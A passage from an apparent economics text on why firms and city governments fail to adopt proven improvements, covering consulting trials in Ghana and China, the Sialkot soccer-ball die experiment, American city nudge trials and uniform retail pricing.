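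In Ghana, consulting did not raise profits. Karlan, Knight and Udry (2014), in *Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana*, recruited 160 tailors in Accra, most of them with three or fewer employees and apprentices. Over a year, consultants from Ernst & Young spent an average of ten hours with each of about half the tailors, teaching record keeping, pricing and customer service. Before the visits, 17 percent of the tailors kept written accounts. After six months, 63 percent of those with a consultant did, but their monthly profits were 26 cedis lower than the control group's, a substantial loss given average profits of around 146 cedis. A year after the visits ended, only 28 percent still kept accounts, and profits had returned to the control group's level.

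Karlan and colleagues interpret this as sensible experimentation, in which the tailors tried the methods, found them unprofitable and stopped. The hidden-cost explanation fits well. The consultants normally charged $75 an hour and spent a total of about 1,200 hours on 77 tailors, so the help was worth nearly $1,200 per tailor at market prices, about as much as a tailor in the control group earned in a year. Written accounts are also probably less useful in a one-person shop than in a mill, since the tailor has no plant manager to monitor.

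The Chinese trial used meetings between managers instead of consultants. Cai and Szeidl (2016), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, studied 2,820 young firms in Nanchang, which averaged 36 workers and £93,000 in yearly profit, according to the article *Business relationships boost firms' performance*. They randomly assigned managers to small groups that met monthly for a year, while a control group held no meetings. The meetings raised revenue by 8.1 percent and also raised profits and management scores. Cai and Szeidl still found these effects a year after the meetings ended.

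The Chinese trial shows what peers contribute more clearly than the Colombian one, because it also randomized who met whom. Firms whose managers met better peers grew faster. Managers shared useful business information more readily when they were not competitors, which supports the Colombian decision to keep rivals apart. But the Chinese managers also found suppliers and customers through the meetings, which hardly happened in Colombia, so part of the Chinese gain came from trade between the firms rather than better management.

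### Effects too small for one trial to see

Most trials would have missed an 8 percent rise in revenue, though a gain of that size is worth having. David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff reviewed trials of business training for small firms, a cheaper form of help that usually takes place in a classroom. The ten estimates that Karlan and colleagues took from the review averaged a gain of 10.5 percent, or 9.5 percent with larger trials weighted more heavily. Only two of the ten were statistically significant, so looking at significance alone could easily give the impression that training seldom works.

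The Ghanaian trial shows why a gain of that size is hard to detect. Tailors' incomes vary a lot from person to person and month to month. The estimated effect of consulting on monthly profit was a loss of 10.4 cedis, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 17.4. The plausible range therefore ran from about a 30 percent loss to about a 16 percent gain, so the trial could not rule out a gain of 10 percent.

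A trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Here that means 2.8 × 17.4, or 49 cedis, a third of the average profit. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of firms, so detecting a 10 percent gain would take about eleven times as many tailors, or nearly 1,800. Cai and Szeidl were among the few researchers who had enough firms.

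Small trials can also overstate effects. When only large estimates can reach statistical significance, the significant ones tend to be too large. This applies to the gains of around 50 percent in Colombia and Mexico. The help there was much more intensive than a training course, so the true effects may well exceed 10 percent, but it would be unwise to plan on growth of 50 percent.

### Longer records from Italy and the United States

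Two older programmes have longer records. Neither assigned firms at random, so the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which researchers compare firms that got help with similar firms that missed it because of outside circumstances.

Under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, Italian managers toured plants in the United States, and American experts then advised their firms in Italy. According to Bruhn and colleagues, the economist Michela Giorcelli found little immediate benefit but growing gains after five, ten and fifteen years. Nicola Bianchi and Giorcelli studied Training Within Industry, an American management training programme of the 1940s, and also found gains that grew over a decade.

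Growing gains fit the theory, associated with Toyota, that one improvement leads to the next. But a firm that gets slightly ahead can also reinvest its extra profit and pull further ahead without improving its management again. The Indian mills seem to fit this second explanation better, since their practices slipped. And if the firms that missed the help had worse prospects to begin with, the gap would have widened over the years anyway. The Colombian follow-up avoids that problem, which makes it valuable despite its small sample.

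### Who buys consulting

If $10,500 can buy even a fraction of the Colombian gain, firms should be paying for it without a government programme. In Mexico, only about a tenth of the control firms used management consultants. When firms without any consultant were asked why, 46 percent mentioned a lack of money and 22 percent mentioned doubts about the benefit. Bruhn and colleagues point out that lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because a consultant confident of the results could let a client pay later.

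In Colombia, the consultants reviewed 151 recommended practices that firms had not adopted. In 6 percent of cases they blamed a shortage of staff or money, and in 58 percent they blamed an owner's mistaken belief that the practice would not pay. As in India, the consultants decided which beliefs were mistaken. The group version of the consulting faced a further obstacle because no one was selling it. A private seller might struggle to start a group, because each firm would worry that the others signing up had nothing to teach.

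*What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) uses Belgian value-added tax records of sales between firms from 2002 to 2023 to identify the clients of the ten largest strategy consultancies. The clients were mostly very large firms with high output per worker, and their total factor productivity tended to be either very high or very low. The median client spent €245,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the average Colombian firm's sales, and most engagements lasted no more than a year.

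Bijnens and colleagues compared each firm that hired consultants with a weighted mix of similar firms that had not. Over the five years after a firm first spent heavily on consultants, its output per worker was on average 3.6 percent higher than the comparison firms' and its wages were 2.7 percent higher. Total factor productivity did not change on average, and profitability, if anything, dipped at first and then recovered. The comparison helps isolate the effect of consulting, but firms often hire consultants because they have already decided to change something, and the method cannot show whether the clients were already starting to outperform similar firms.

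Taken at face value, the Belgian figures help explain why many firms in rich countries do not hire strategy consultants. Workers' wages rose, but the owners, who paid for the consulting, saw no clear rise in profit. Smaller and less productive clients gained more, although such firms rarely hire consultants. But these clients had chosen to pay for advice, so a small firm that has never done so might gain less.

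## Soccer-ball makers in Sialkot and a die that saved material

A consulting project changes dozens of routines at once, so it is hard to tell why a firm had not already adopted any particular one. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in Sialkot, Pakistan, of a single metal tool whose benefit anyone could check by counting the pieces cut from a sheet. The researchers gave the tool to 35 soccer-ball makers for free. Fifteen months later, only five had used it for more than a trial run.

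About 40 percent of the world's soccer balls come from Sialkot, according to *Columbia Economists Use Soccer Balls to Study the Adoption of Innovative Technology* in Columbia News. When the study began, 135 firms there made about 30 million balls a year. The firms exported almost all of them and competed with Chinese makers for customers, so weak competition probably doesn't explain what happened.

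### A denser way to cut pentagons

A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. A cutter lays a metal die on a sheet of rexine, a cloth-backed artificial leather, and a hydraulic press pushes the die through it like a cookie cutter. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so a skilled cutter wastes only about 8 percent of a sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and the usual die, which cut two at a time joined along a full edge, wasted 20 to 24 percent. Firms sold the scraps to brickmakers, who burned them.

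The researchers had hoped to find a useful technique that already existed but had not spread. They paid a consultant $4,125 to develop a new one, without success. Then Eric Verhoogen, one of the economists, noticed an unfamiliar cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese ball factory. He and the architect Annalisa Guzzini used it to design a die in which neighbouring pentagons share half an edge. The researchers later learned that mathematicians had described the pattern in 1990 and that it appeared in Wikipedia's article on pentagons. Hales and Kusner (2016), in *Packings of Regular Pentagons in the Plane*, proved that no arrangement of equal regular pentagons covers a larger share of a flat surface than this one, which covers (5 − √5)/3, or about 92 percent.

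With the new die, a cutter could get 272 pentagons from a standard sheet instead of about 250. At the median firm, the material cost of a pentagon fell by 6.76 percent. The saving on a whole ball was smaller, because pentagons account for about a third of the rexine and rexine for about 45 percent of total cost:

6.76% × 0.33 × 0.448 ≈ 1.0%

The new die was also slower to use. The researchers cautiously assumed that cutting pentagons would take twice as long and that owners would pay cutters in full for the extra time. Cutters' wages were about 0.45 percent of total cost, and pentagons took about a third of their time, so the extra pay would add about 0.15 percent to costs. The net saving at the median firm was 0.82 percent of cost. With profit margins averaging about 8 percent, that would raise profit by roughly a tenth.

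The median firm would save $413 a month. A two-pentagon die cost about $100. Some firms would also need a $100 die for a machine that widens the stitching holes, and a new printing screen for about $8. At that rate, a firm that needed only one set of all three would recover its $208 in about half a month. Atkin and colleagues assumed that every cutter would need a set, which gives longer payback times.

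| What the firm pays for | Cost per cutter | Median monthly saving per cutter | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the equipment | $208 | $149 | about 6 weeks |
| The equipment, if the die is free | $108 | $149 | about 3 weeks |
| The same, plus $320 for training and bonuses | $428 | $149 | just under 3 months |

Firms that made very few balls would wait longer for a net gain, more than eight months in the slowest tenth of cases. Nearly all the other firms had a clear gain available and had not taken it.

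### Fifteen months with a free die

In May 2012, the researchers randomly divided 132 firms into three groups. They gave 35 firms the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash, the price of the original four-pentagon die, to test whether firms simply lacked money. The remaining 79 got nothing. In the demonstration, the firm's own cutter practised until he got 272 pentagons from one sheet, and no cutter needed more than three sheets to do it. Firms given the die could exchange it for another size or for a lighter two-pentagon version, and 19 did.

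Atkin and colleagues counted a firm as an adopter once it had made more than 1,000 balls with the die. By August 2013, 5 of the 35 firms given a free die had adopted it, compared with none of the 18 given cash and 1 of the 79 given nothing. The researchers had expected the 35 firms to adopt the die quickly and had planned to study how it spread from them to the rest.

The one adopter that had received nothing was among the largest firms in the city. It had ordered 32 of the dies by then, on nine occasions, and it later used them for all its pentagons. It is hard to see why it would have done this if the die were unprofitable. Unlike the more than 90 percent of firms that paid purely by the piece, it paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, partly because a foreign client had pressed it to guarantee the minimum wage.

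### What the die did to a cutter's pay

A cutter on a piece rate earns a fixed sum for each ball, typically about 1.5 rupees, and nothing for saving rexine. The owner keeps the material saved by a slower die, but the cutter finishes fewer balls in a day and earns less unless the owner raises the rate.

How much he loses depends on how much slower the die is, which cutters could not know in advance. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* puts a cutter's income at about $150 a month. If pentagons took twice as long, he would lose a quarter of that, or about $37. The actual slowdown was much smaller. In an appendix also called *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2016) list the times of ten cutters who later had about a month to practise. They averaged 2 minutes 45 seconds a sheet (2 minutes 52 seconds in the main paper), compared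 with a typical 2 minutes 15 seconds for the old die. Each sheet also yielded more pentagons, so the time per pentagon rose by only about 12 percent. At that speed, a cutter would lose about $6 a month and the firm would save well over $100, so the owner could easily have made up the loss.

In early 2013, the researchers asked owners who had the free die why they were not using it. Ten of the 18 who answered gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. Four named problems with printing. A new screen design cost only about $6, so the printers may have been unwilling too.

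Some cutters also misled their employers. During a later visit to one firm, a cutter got 279 pentagons from a sheet and told the survey team privately that the new die gave him 10 to 12 extra. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter said he got only two to four extra. The owner told him to cut a sheet on the spot, and he got 275. The firm later adopted the die.

### Why an owner might follow biased advice

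Owners know that cutters dislike slower tools. Atkin and colleagues built a model to show that following a cutter's advice about such a tool can be sensible even for an owner who knows the advice is biased.

In the model, an owner has heard of a new die but does not know which of three kinds it is. It may be slower and save nothing, slower but save material, or faster with the same material cost. The cutter knows which kind it is. The owner sets a piece rate, the cutter gives advice, and the owner then decides whether to adopt the die.

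Suppose the owner's estimates are as follows. The figures are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

| Kind of die | Owner's estimate of its chance | Owner's gain from adopting | Cutter's advice on a fixed piece rate | Cutter's advice if pay rises when material is saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, saves nothing | 60% | −$300 | Against | Against |
| Slower, saves material | 10% | +$400 | Against | For |
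| Faster, same material | 30% | +$300 | For | For |

An owner who adopts without asking can expect to lose $50, since 0.6 × (−300) + 0.1 × 400 + 0.3 × 300 = −50. An owner who follows the cutter's advice adopts only the faster die and can expect to gain $90 (0.3 × 300). When the cutter advises against a die, the owner knows there is still a one-in-seven chance that it saves material, but adopting it would lose about $200 on average. So the owner is right to follow the advice, even though this sometimes means missing a die that saves material.

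The cutter's advice is biased because his pay does not depend on material costs. In the appendix, output is the speed of the die, s, times the cutter's effort, e. At a piece rate of β, his payoff is his pay, βse, minus the disutility of effort, e²/2. He maximizes this by choosing e = βs, which gives him β²s²/2. For a given rate, this payoff depends only on speed, so he favours any faster die and opposes any slower one.

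The owner can change this by promising a higher rate if the die proves to save material once it is in use. In the model, the best supplement is half the material saved on each unit. The cutter then gains from recommending a slower die that saves material, but still has no reason to recommend one that saves nothing, because it would not trigger the supplement. His advice matches the owner's interest in all three cases. In the example, the owner's expected gain rises from $90 to $130, assuming the $400 is what remains after the higher pay.

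An earlier change in Sialkot fits the model well. Before 1994, cutters used a die that made one pentagon at a time. The two-pentagon die that replaced it was much faster and used about the same amount of material, so owners and cutters both gained. All 14 owners who could remember said they had adopted it within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. They were recalling events from two decades earlier, but the contrast with the response to the new die is large.

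The evidence that owners acted on their cutters' advice is weaker. In late 2014, ten owners said they had consulted their head cutter. All three whose cutter favoured the die had adopted it, compared with two of the six whose cutter opposed it. Poorly informed or misleading advice could also explain some of the mistaken beliefs that consultants found among the owners of the Indian mills.

### Bonuses for showing what the die could do

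If cutters were resisting the die because of their pay, paying them to demonstrate it should lead firms to adopt it. In September 2013, Atkin and colleagues tested this on the 31 firms that had received the die and were still making balls. They randomly chose 16 firms and gave them a reminder of the die's benefits and an offer of another demonstration. At the other 15, they did the same but also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered bonuses of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's income each.

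The workers got a third of the money at once and the rest if they passed a test in front of the owner about a month later. The cutter's target was 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes, with a little leeway. The researchers also provided 20 sheets for practice and $50 for overheads.

| | Bonus group | Reminder group |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet using it | 13 | 13 |
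| Of these, accepted the bonus offer | 8 | not offered |
| Of these, adopted within six months | 5 | 0 |

That brought the number of firms using the die to 7 of 15 in the bonus group and 3 of 16 in the reminder group, a difference of 28 percentage points. After adjusting for firm size and earlier adoption, the researchers estimated an intention-to-treat effect of 32 percentage points. About a year after the offer, the estimate was 27 points, because one firm in the reminder group had adopted the die by then.

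The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015), reports that a majority of the firms that took up the payment scheme adopted the die. That majority is of the eight firms that accepted the scheme. Of the 13 that could have accepted, only 5 adopted the die. The firms that refused may have had the least to gain or the most stubborn cutters. One cutter turned the bonus down because he expected no share of the saved material and thought $150 was "not worth all the tensions in future."

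The adopters used the die extensively. When the researchers raised the threshold for adoption from 1,000 balls to 10,000, the estimated effect was slightly larger, and no firm in the reminder group met the new threshold. The researchers did not measure whether profits rose.

### Other explanations for the five adopters

Five firms is a small number. If the bonus had done nothing and the same five would have adopted anyway, there would be about a 1 in 50 chance of all five landing in the bonus group. This figure ignores how the researchers sorted firms before assigning them. Their permutation test accounts for the sorting, and none of the 25,872,000 possible assignments would have given a larger effect at six months. The result is weaker after a year, when about 6 percent of assignments would have given a more extreme effect, or 12 percent if adoption is judged from survey answers alone, without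 the survey team's field reports. The bonus probably worked, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

Atkin and colleagues argue that their $320 bonus did not work simply by subsidizing the cost of learning to use the die, because a cost large enough to explain low adoption in the first 15 months would be too large for $320 to matter. Suppose an owner sees a 50 percent chance that the die works and borrows at 25 percent a year, the highest rate any firm reported. A saving of $149 a month is then worth about $8,000 today, or $4,000 after allowing for the chance that the die fails. An owner who still declines must expect hidden costs of more than $4,000 per cutter, and a $320 subsidy would change few such decisions. In the researchers' simulations, a subsidy alone raised adoption by only 1 to 10 percentage points, as long as owners gave the die at least a 5 percent chance of working.

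If owners gave it only a 1 percent chance, the simulated effect was 24 points, close to the actual effect. Atkin and colleagues find such doubt implausible because the owners had watched the demonstrations. But the demonstrations also count against their own account, since an owner who had watched his cutter get 272 pentagons should have been hard to persuade that the die saved almost nothing. Perhaps owners doubted that the cutter could keep it up in daily work, or perhaps many were not deceived and just wanted to avoid a fight. Most of those asked in 2013 gave unwilling cutters as their main reason, although doubt about the die's profitability was also on the list. Open refusal may have mattered as much as misleading advice, and the bonus would weaken either one.

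A reminder alone is not a good explanation, since the other 16 firms got one and none adopted the die in the next six months. The researchers had already been visiting for over a year and had spent far more than $320 surveying each firm, so the bonus is unlikely to have worked by signalling their confidence in the die. It is harder to rule out the effect of telling owners in the bonus group why their cutters might resist. An owner who knows this may discount the cutter's objections, or insist on seeing a sheet cut, without any bonus. The trial would have needed a third group, given the explanation but no money, to show how much each contributed. Either way, the result supports the view that a conflict of interest inside the firm was a large part of why firms had not adopted the die.

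### Why the owners had kept the piece rate

Outsiders designed the bonus in a few months, and the owners could have done the same. Even if they had paid the whole $320 themselves, the median payback time would have been under three months. In late 2014, the researchers asked 18 owners why they had not offered their workers an incentive to use the die.

| Owner's reason | Owners |
|---|---|
| Workers would expect extra pay for other tasks | 6 |
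| Other workers would think it unfair | 3 |
| Did not think of it | 3 |
| Such incentives are not common | 2 |
| The benefit was not large enough | 1 |
| Other | 3 |

Cutters did not raise the matter either. Eleven of the 14 who answered said it was not their place to make suggestions about pay.

Piece rates in Sialkot rarely changed. Over 13 months in which prices rose by 8.4 percent, 10 of 24 firms left their head cutter's rate as it was. Most rates were round numbers, such as 1, 1.5 or 2 rupees a ball. A practised cutter needed only about 0.06 rupees more per ball to be no worse off with the die, but the next usual step up was half a rupee. Firms could have afforded even that, because the die saved about 2 rupees of material on an ordinary promotional ball. The owners' worry about setting a precedent is therefore a more convincing reason for not raising rates than the cost of the raise.

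A fixed rate can also be useful to an owner, because cutters who find a faster way of working may hide it if they expect the owner to lower the rate. Once pay depends on which tool a cutter uses, he may fear that the next fast tool will bring a pay cut. The last big improvement in cutting had saved time, so owners had little reason to design a pay scheme around tools that save material.

Atkin and colleagues think most owners knew they could tie pay to savings but expected too few such inventions to make it worthwhile. In the example above, the conditional wage adds only $40 to the owner's expected gain, so it would not be worth offering if bad feeling or lost trust reduced that gain by slightly more than $40. In Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics*, their co-author Amit Khandelwal says that owners who want truthful reports about new technologies may need to share the benefits with their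 workers.

Low expectations explain why no such scheme existed before the researchers arrived. They explain less convincingly why an owner would leave a free die unused for the next 15 months, when he could have offered one cutter a few dollars a month. One owner in the second trial said he had done almost exactly that. His cutter needed an extra 15 minutes for every 25 sheets, so the owner paid him another 100 rupees a day, about a dollar, and called it no big deal. The researchers did not count the firm among the adopters because they could not confirm that it had made 1,000 balls with the die.

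## American city governments that seldom used their own trial results

The ball makers in Sialkot had to judge the new die partly on the word of cutters who stood to lose from it. American city governments had better information about a set of small improvements, because they had tested them in randomized trials on their own residents, but they still seldom adopted them. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials in 30 cities and found that the cities had adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases.

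The trials tested nudges, small changes in wording or presentation meant to change what people do without new rules or payments. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the British government, opened a North American office in 2015 and ran the trials with 67 city departments up to 2019.

### A reworded tax letter in Denver

Denver was already sending businesses a letter urging them to "Go Green!" and file their taxes online, but its effect had levelled off. In a trial with 32,866 businesses, some got the usual letter, some got a version about the time they would lose by not filing online, and others got a version saying that most of their peers already had an online account. According to the Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Cities* (2016), 1.7 percent of businesses registered after the usual letter, 3.0 percent after the one about lost time and 3.4 percent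 after the one about their peers. The letter about peers doubled the registration rate, adding 17 registrations per thousand businesses.

On average, the 73 trials raised the outcome the city cared about, such as the share of people paying a bill, by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 15 percent. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) explain in an earlier draft of their paper why the nudges should have been easy to keep. City staff had helped design them, and the city's lawyers and communications staff had cleared them. The team's advice was free, though the city paid for printing and staff time. Afterwards the team gave each city a short, non-technical report and a presentation. When the researchers got in touch years later, 14 of the 15 contacts who mentioned the results remembered them correctly.

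The researchers began contacting the departments in March 2021 and needed a year to get answers about all 73 trials. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used at least one tested version after the trial, even if it had since stopped.

### What predicted adoption

Before publishing the results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people to predict them. Most were researchers, and the rest included nudge unit staff and government workers. On average, they expected cities to adopt 32 percent of the nudges, which was close to the actual rate, but they were much worse at predicting which nudges cities would adopt.

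| Trials | Adopted | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 25% (4 of 16) | 11% |
| Positive effect that could be chance | 25% (6 of 24) | 23% |
| Positive, statistically significant effect | 30% (10 of 33) | 47% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% (4 of 24) | 13% |
| Middle third | 28% (7 of 25) | 32% |
| Largest third | 38% (9 of 24) | 49% |
| Smaller cities | 22% (8 of 36) | 32% |
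| Larger cities | 32% (12 of 37) | 33% |
| City not certified as well run and data-driven | 24% (7 of 29) | 24% |
| City certified | 30% (13 of 44) | 42% |
| All the original staff had left the department | 19% (5 of 27) | 18% |
| At least one was still there | 33% (15 of 46) | 44% |
| Trial created a new message | 12% (6 of 52) | 30% |
| Trial changed an existing message | 67% (14 of 21) | 41% |

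Cities were hardly more likely to adopt a nudge that had clearly succeeded than one that had done nothing or made matters worse. They adopted nudges with larger effects somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences by city size and certification. Staff departures may have mattered, as they did in the Indian mills, but the associated gap in adoption could also be due to chance. It shrinks from 14 percentage points to 7 once the researchers account for the other factors.

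The gap in adoption between new and existing messages was 55 percentage points, five times what the forecasters expected. Government workers came closest, predicting 22 points. Given one adopted and one unadopted trial chosen at random, someone who knew only how strong the results were would pick out the adopted one 58 percent of the time, little better than chance. Knowing instead only whether each message already existed would raise that to 78 percent.

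### Letters that already had a place in the routine

DellaVigna and colleagues explain the difference by splitting adoption into two steps, first deciding to send something and then choosing the wording. If a department mails a letter about business taxes every year, someone already sends it, so only the wording is left to decide. Nobody has the job of resending a letter that existed only for the trial.

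The departments' later decisions fit this account. In 46 of the 52 trials with a new message, they sent nothing afterwards, and in the other six they used a tested nudge. In the trials with existing messages, they switched to the nudge in 14 cases, returned to the old wording in five and stopped sending anything in two.

Departments also seem to have followed the evidence when they had a routine for acting on it. They adopted the nudge in 9 of the 10 existing messages where it had a clear positive effect, and in 5 of the other 11. With so few trials, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Departments adopted only 1 of the 23 new messages that had a clear positive effect. Two of the new messages they dropped had raised the outcome by more than 20 points.

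Adoption after trials elsewhere has followed a similar pattern. Among 41 projects funded by the American aid agency USAID, those that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to reach a large population as those that had to build one. But existing networks may also have been cheaper, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of having a routine.

### Postage and staff time

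A new letter requires unbudgeted spending on paper and stamps, so cost could explain the gap just as well as inertia. But sending more emails and text messages costs almost nothing, so if cost were the obstacle, cities should have kept using new electronic messages about as often as existing ones.

| How the city sent the message | New message adopted | Existing message adopted |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | 7% (2 of 28) | 64% (9 of 14) |
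| Electronically | 17% (4 of 24) | 83% (5 of 6) |

The gap between existing and new messages was just as large for electronic ones. Only six electronic messages were existing ones, so the 83 percent figure for that group is imprecise, but postage cannot explain why cities dropped 20 of the 24 new ones.

Staff time is harder to rule out. Someone has to pull the list of late payers, check it and answer the calls that follow, even if the message is an email. In some trials the time needed was obviously small compared with the gain. Lexington, Kentucky, enclosed a courtesy letter with overdue sewer bills, and staff handwrote on each envelope that the customer really needed to read it. The Behavioral Insights Team reports that five people wrote on about 1,500 envelopes in less than two hours, or under ten hours of work in total. The letter raised the share of customers making a payment by 34.2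 percentage points and brought in over $112,000 after printing and postage, although some of them might have paid later anyway.

Other gains were small enough that the cost of staff time mattered. In New Orleans, a courtesy letter to owners of neglected property could have saved the city up to $37,000 a year in inspections and enforcement. If continuing the letters took a fifth of the time of an employee who cost $80,000 a year, the city would spend $16,000 on staff time and save up to $21,000 overall. A department head with larger problems could reasonably decide not to pursue it.

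DellaVigna and colleagues also asked 62 city employees, some in cities that had dropped an effective nudge, what would help their city send a successful message routinely. On a scale from 1 to 5, employees gave the highest rating, 4.25, to having decision-makers make it a priority. Money for sending the messages got 3.53, reminders 3.23 and stronger evidence 3.16. One employee wrote that if managers do not expect evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list." Employees may be inclined to blame their superiors, but their low rating for stronger evidence agrees with the adoption figures. Of the five explanations for unclaimed gains, failure to carry out or keep up an improvement fits the cities best.

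### Whether the departments were different

Departments were not randomly assigned to test new or existing messages, and those that already send a lot of mail may be better organized. The researchers therefore compared trials within the same city and found a gap of 59 points, slightly larger than before. This estimate depends on ten cities that ran both kinds of trial. Controlling for policy area, staff seniority and several other factors gave a gap of 60 points.

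Departments within a city can still differ. Those with existing messages put more of their forms online, which suggests a somewhat better system for communicating with residents, but they did not update the forms more often. Officials may also have intended some new messages as one-off campaigns. Such differences could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

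Another possibility is that officials had strong opinions before the trial and gave its result little weight. In the researchers' model, an official's estimate after a trial is a weighted average of the earlier belief and the result:

new estimate = (1 − w) × earlier belief + w × trial result

The weight w that officials give a trial's result is larger when the trial is more precise or the official is less certain beforehand. The model fits the adoption data best if officials expected a nudge to add 0.4 points and were sure enough to give a trial of median precision a weight of only 0.13. A trial that found a gain of 5 points would then raise their estimate to about 1 point (0.87 × 0.4 + 0.13 × 5). Such confidence would be far too high, since the actual effects ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 34. It also fits poorly with the evidence from existing messages, where officials seem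 to have taken the results seriously.

In an experiment in Brazil, Jonas Hjort and others invited randomly chosen mayors to a session on reminder letters for taxpayers and gave those who came a template. More than a year later, 8.3 percent of the invited mayors' cities sent a letter with all three recommended features, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the session persuaded 42 percent of the cities already sending a letter to add the features, but only 3 percent of the cities without one to start sending a letter that had them. But the 42 percent estimate is very imprecise, and a model that gives existing letters no special effect fits the data about as well.

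### How much the cities lost

DellaVigna and colleagues estimated the gain the cities missed by assuming that each nudge would keep working as well as it had in its trial. If the cities had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, their outcomes would have improved by 2.70 points on average. The nudges they adopted accounted for 0.89 points, so they lost two thirds of the available gain. About 85 percent of the loss came from new messages, which yielded 0.32 of a possible 2.48 points, while existing messages yielded 2.31 of a possible 3.24.

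The cities lost some of this by adopting few nudges and some by adopting the wrong ones. Across the 73 trials, the most effective version in each had an average effect of 2.33 points, so adopting the best version from 20 trials chosen at random would have gained about 0.64 points (20/73 × 2.33). The cities' actual choices gained only a quarter of a point more.

The published ranges also set a minimum for the possible gain from the 20 best nudges. Effects were at most 0.19 points in the bottom third of trials and at most 1.7 in the middle third. The top 24 trials must therefore account for at least 2 of the 2.70 points, and the best 20 of them for at least 1.7. If the cities had adopted the 20 best nudges instead of the 20 they chose, they would have nearly doubled their gain.

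The true loss is probably smaller, because the largest effects in a set of trials are usually partly due to luck, and a letter may become less effective once people have seen it a few times. A point also matters more in some trials than in others, since the outcomes ranged from paying fines to attending town hall meetings.

The cities also got some benefits that the adoption rate does not measure. After 22 percent of the trials, staff said they had used the idea in another message or that the city had run further trials. One department dropped its text reminders for court hearings but later sent similarly worded texts about citations. Departments reported this wider use more often after a statistically significant result, so the evidence may have influenced them.

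### Retail chains that charge one price everywhere

The lack of a profit motive may not fully explain the cities' inaction. A city official who recovers another $100,000 in sewer bills keeps none of it, but large American retailers also seem to pass up profits, even though they have a profit motive, many rivals and detailed sales records.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers and local competition vary widely between stores. They estimated that the median chain would earn $16 million more profit a year if it set the best price in each store.

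The best price depends on how strongly shoppers react to price changes. If a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by e percent, the most profitable price is the cost of the item times e/(e − 1). Suppose an item costs the chain $1, and e is 3 in one store and 2.5 in another. The best prices are then $1.50 and $1.67. A single price of $1.58 differs from the best price by about 5 percent in each store, but reduces the profit on the item by less than 1 percent. A manager could easily overlook a loss that small on any one item, even if the losses add up to millions of dollars across a chain with thousands of items and hundreds of stores.

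DellaVigna and Gentzkow give most weight to managerial inertia and concern for brand image as explanations for uniform pricing. Shoppers who find the same shampoo at a higher price across town may feel cheated. If so, uniform prices protect future sales, and part of the $16 million is not a loss. A chain that commits to one price everywhere may also give its rivals less reason to start local price wars. Inertia is more plausible because average prices differ between chains broadly as the researchers' benchmark would predict, so the chains seem to adjust prices to their customers as a whole but not store by store.

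Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (*Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, 2019) offer a less critical explanation. They estimated demand for 2,000 brands and found that stores of the same chain in the same local market have fairly similar customers. A chain also cannot easily tell from its own data which of those stores could charge more. This explains uniform prices within a city better than uniform prices across rich and poor cities. It also means that a manager would need experiments to find the right price for each store before the chain could collect the $16 million.

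### Companies with their own experiments

Car rental companies usually charge the same for an old car as for a new one of the same type. *The Flat Rental Puzzle* (Cho and Rust, 2010) describes a trial in which one company cut prices for cars more than two years old by an average of 13 percent. Revenue from those cars quadrupled, which more than made up for a 16 percent fall in revenue from newer cars. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos report that the company did not adopt such pricing afterward. Like many of the cities, it left its trial result unused, even though it could have kept the extra money.

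One company's example doesn't show how common this is, and DellaVigna and colleagues know of no comprehensive record of what firms do with their experiments. Their forecasters expected firms to follow evidence more closely than cities do. The researchers suspect that inertia is a problem even for firms that test versions of a web page every day, because someone still has to decide to switch. Some companies avoid the problem with software that automatically adopts the best-performing version.

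Automatic adoption works only if test results are reliable, and employees can have reasons to produce unreliable ones. In *Rewarding Noise*, Kessler (2026) studied tests at Amazon, where product teams choose what to test and someone else decides what to launch. If the company judges teams by their raw results, a team can do well by running many imprecise tests, since a few will show large gains by luck.

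The remedy is to take a weighted average of the test result and a realistic earlier belief, as in the model of city officials. Suppose ideas typically have effects within about 1 point of zero. A result of 4 points with a standard error of 2 then counts as a gain of only 0.8 points, while the same result with a standard error of 0.5 counts as 3.2. After part of Amazon's business began judging tests this way in 2024, teams ran fewer but more precise tests, and the true effects of the ideas they tested varied more. The ratio of real differences to noise more than doubled. Other changes at the company may have contributed, but Kessler's model predicts this pattern if teams had been responding to the old reward.

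## A car assembly plant: how organizations learn and forget

City departments usually acted on a trial's result only when they already had a routine for doing so. Factories often have such routines, and some get better for years without consultants, free tools or bonuses from outside. At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, the owners made no new investment for 15 years from the mid-1930s, apart from minor repairs and replacements for broken equipment. Output per worker still rose by about 2 percent a year, or about 35 percent in total, according to an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

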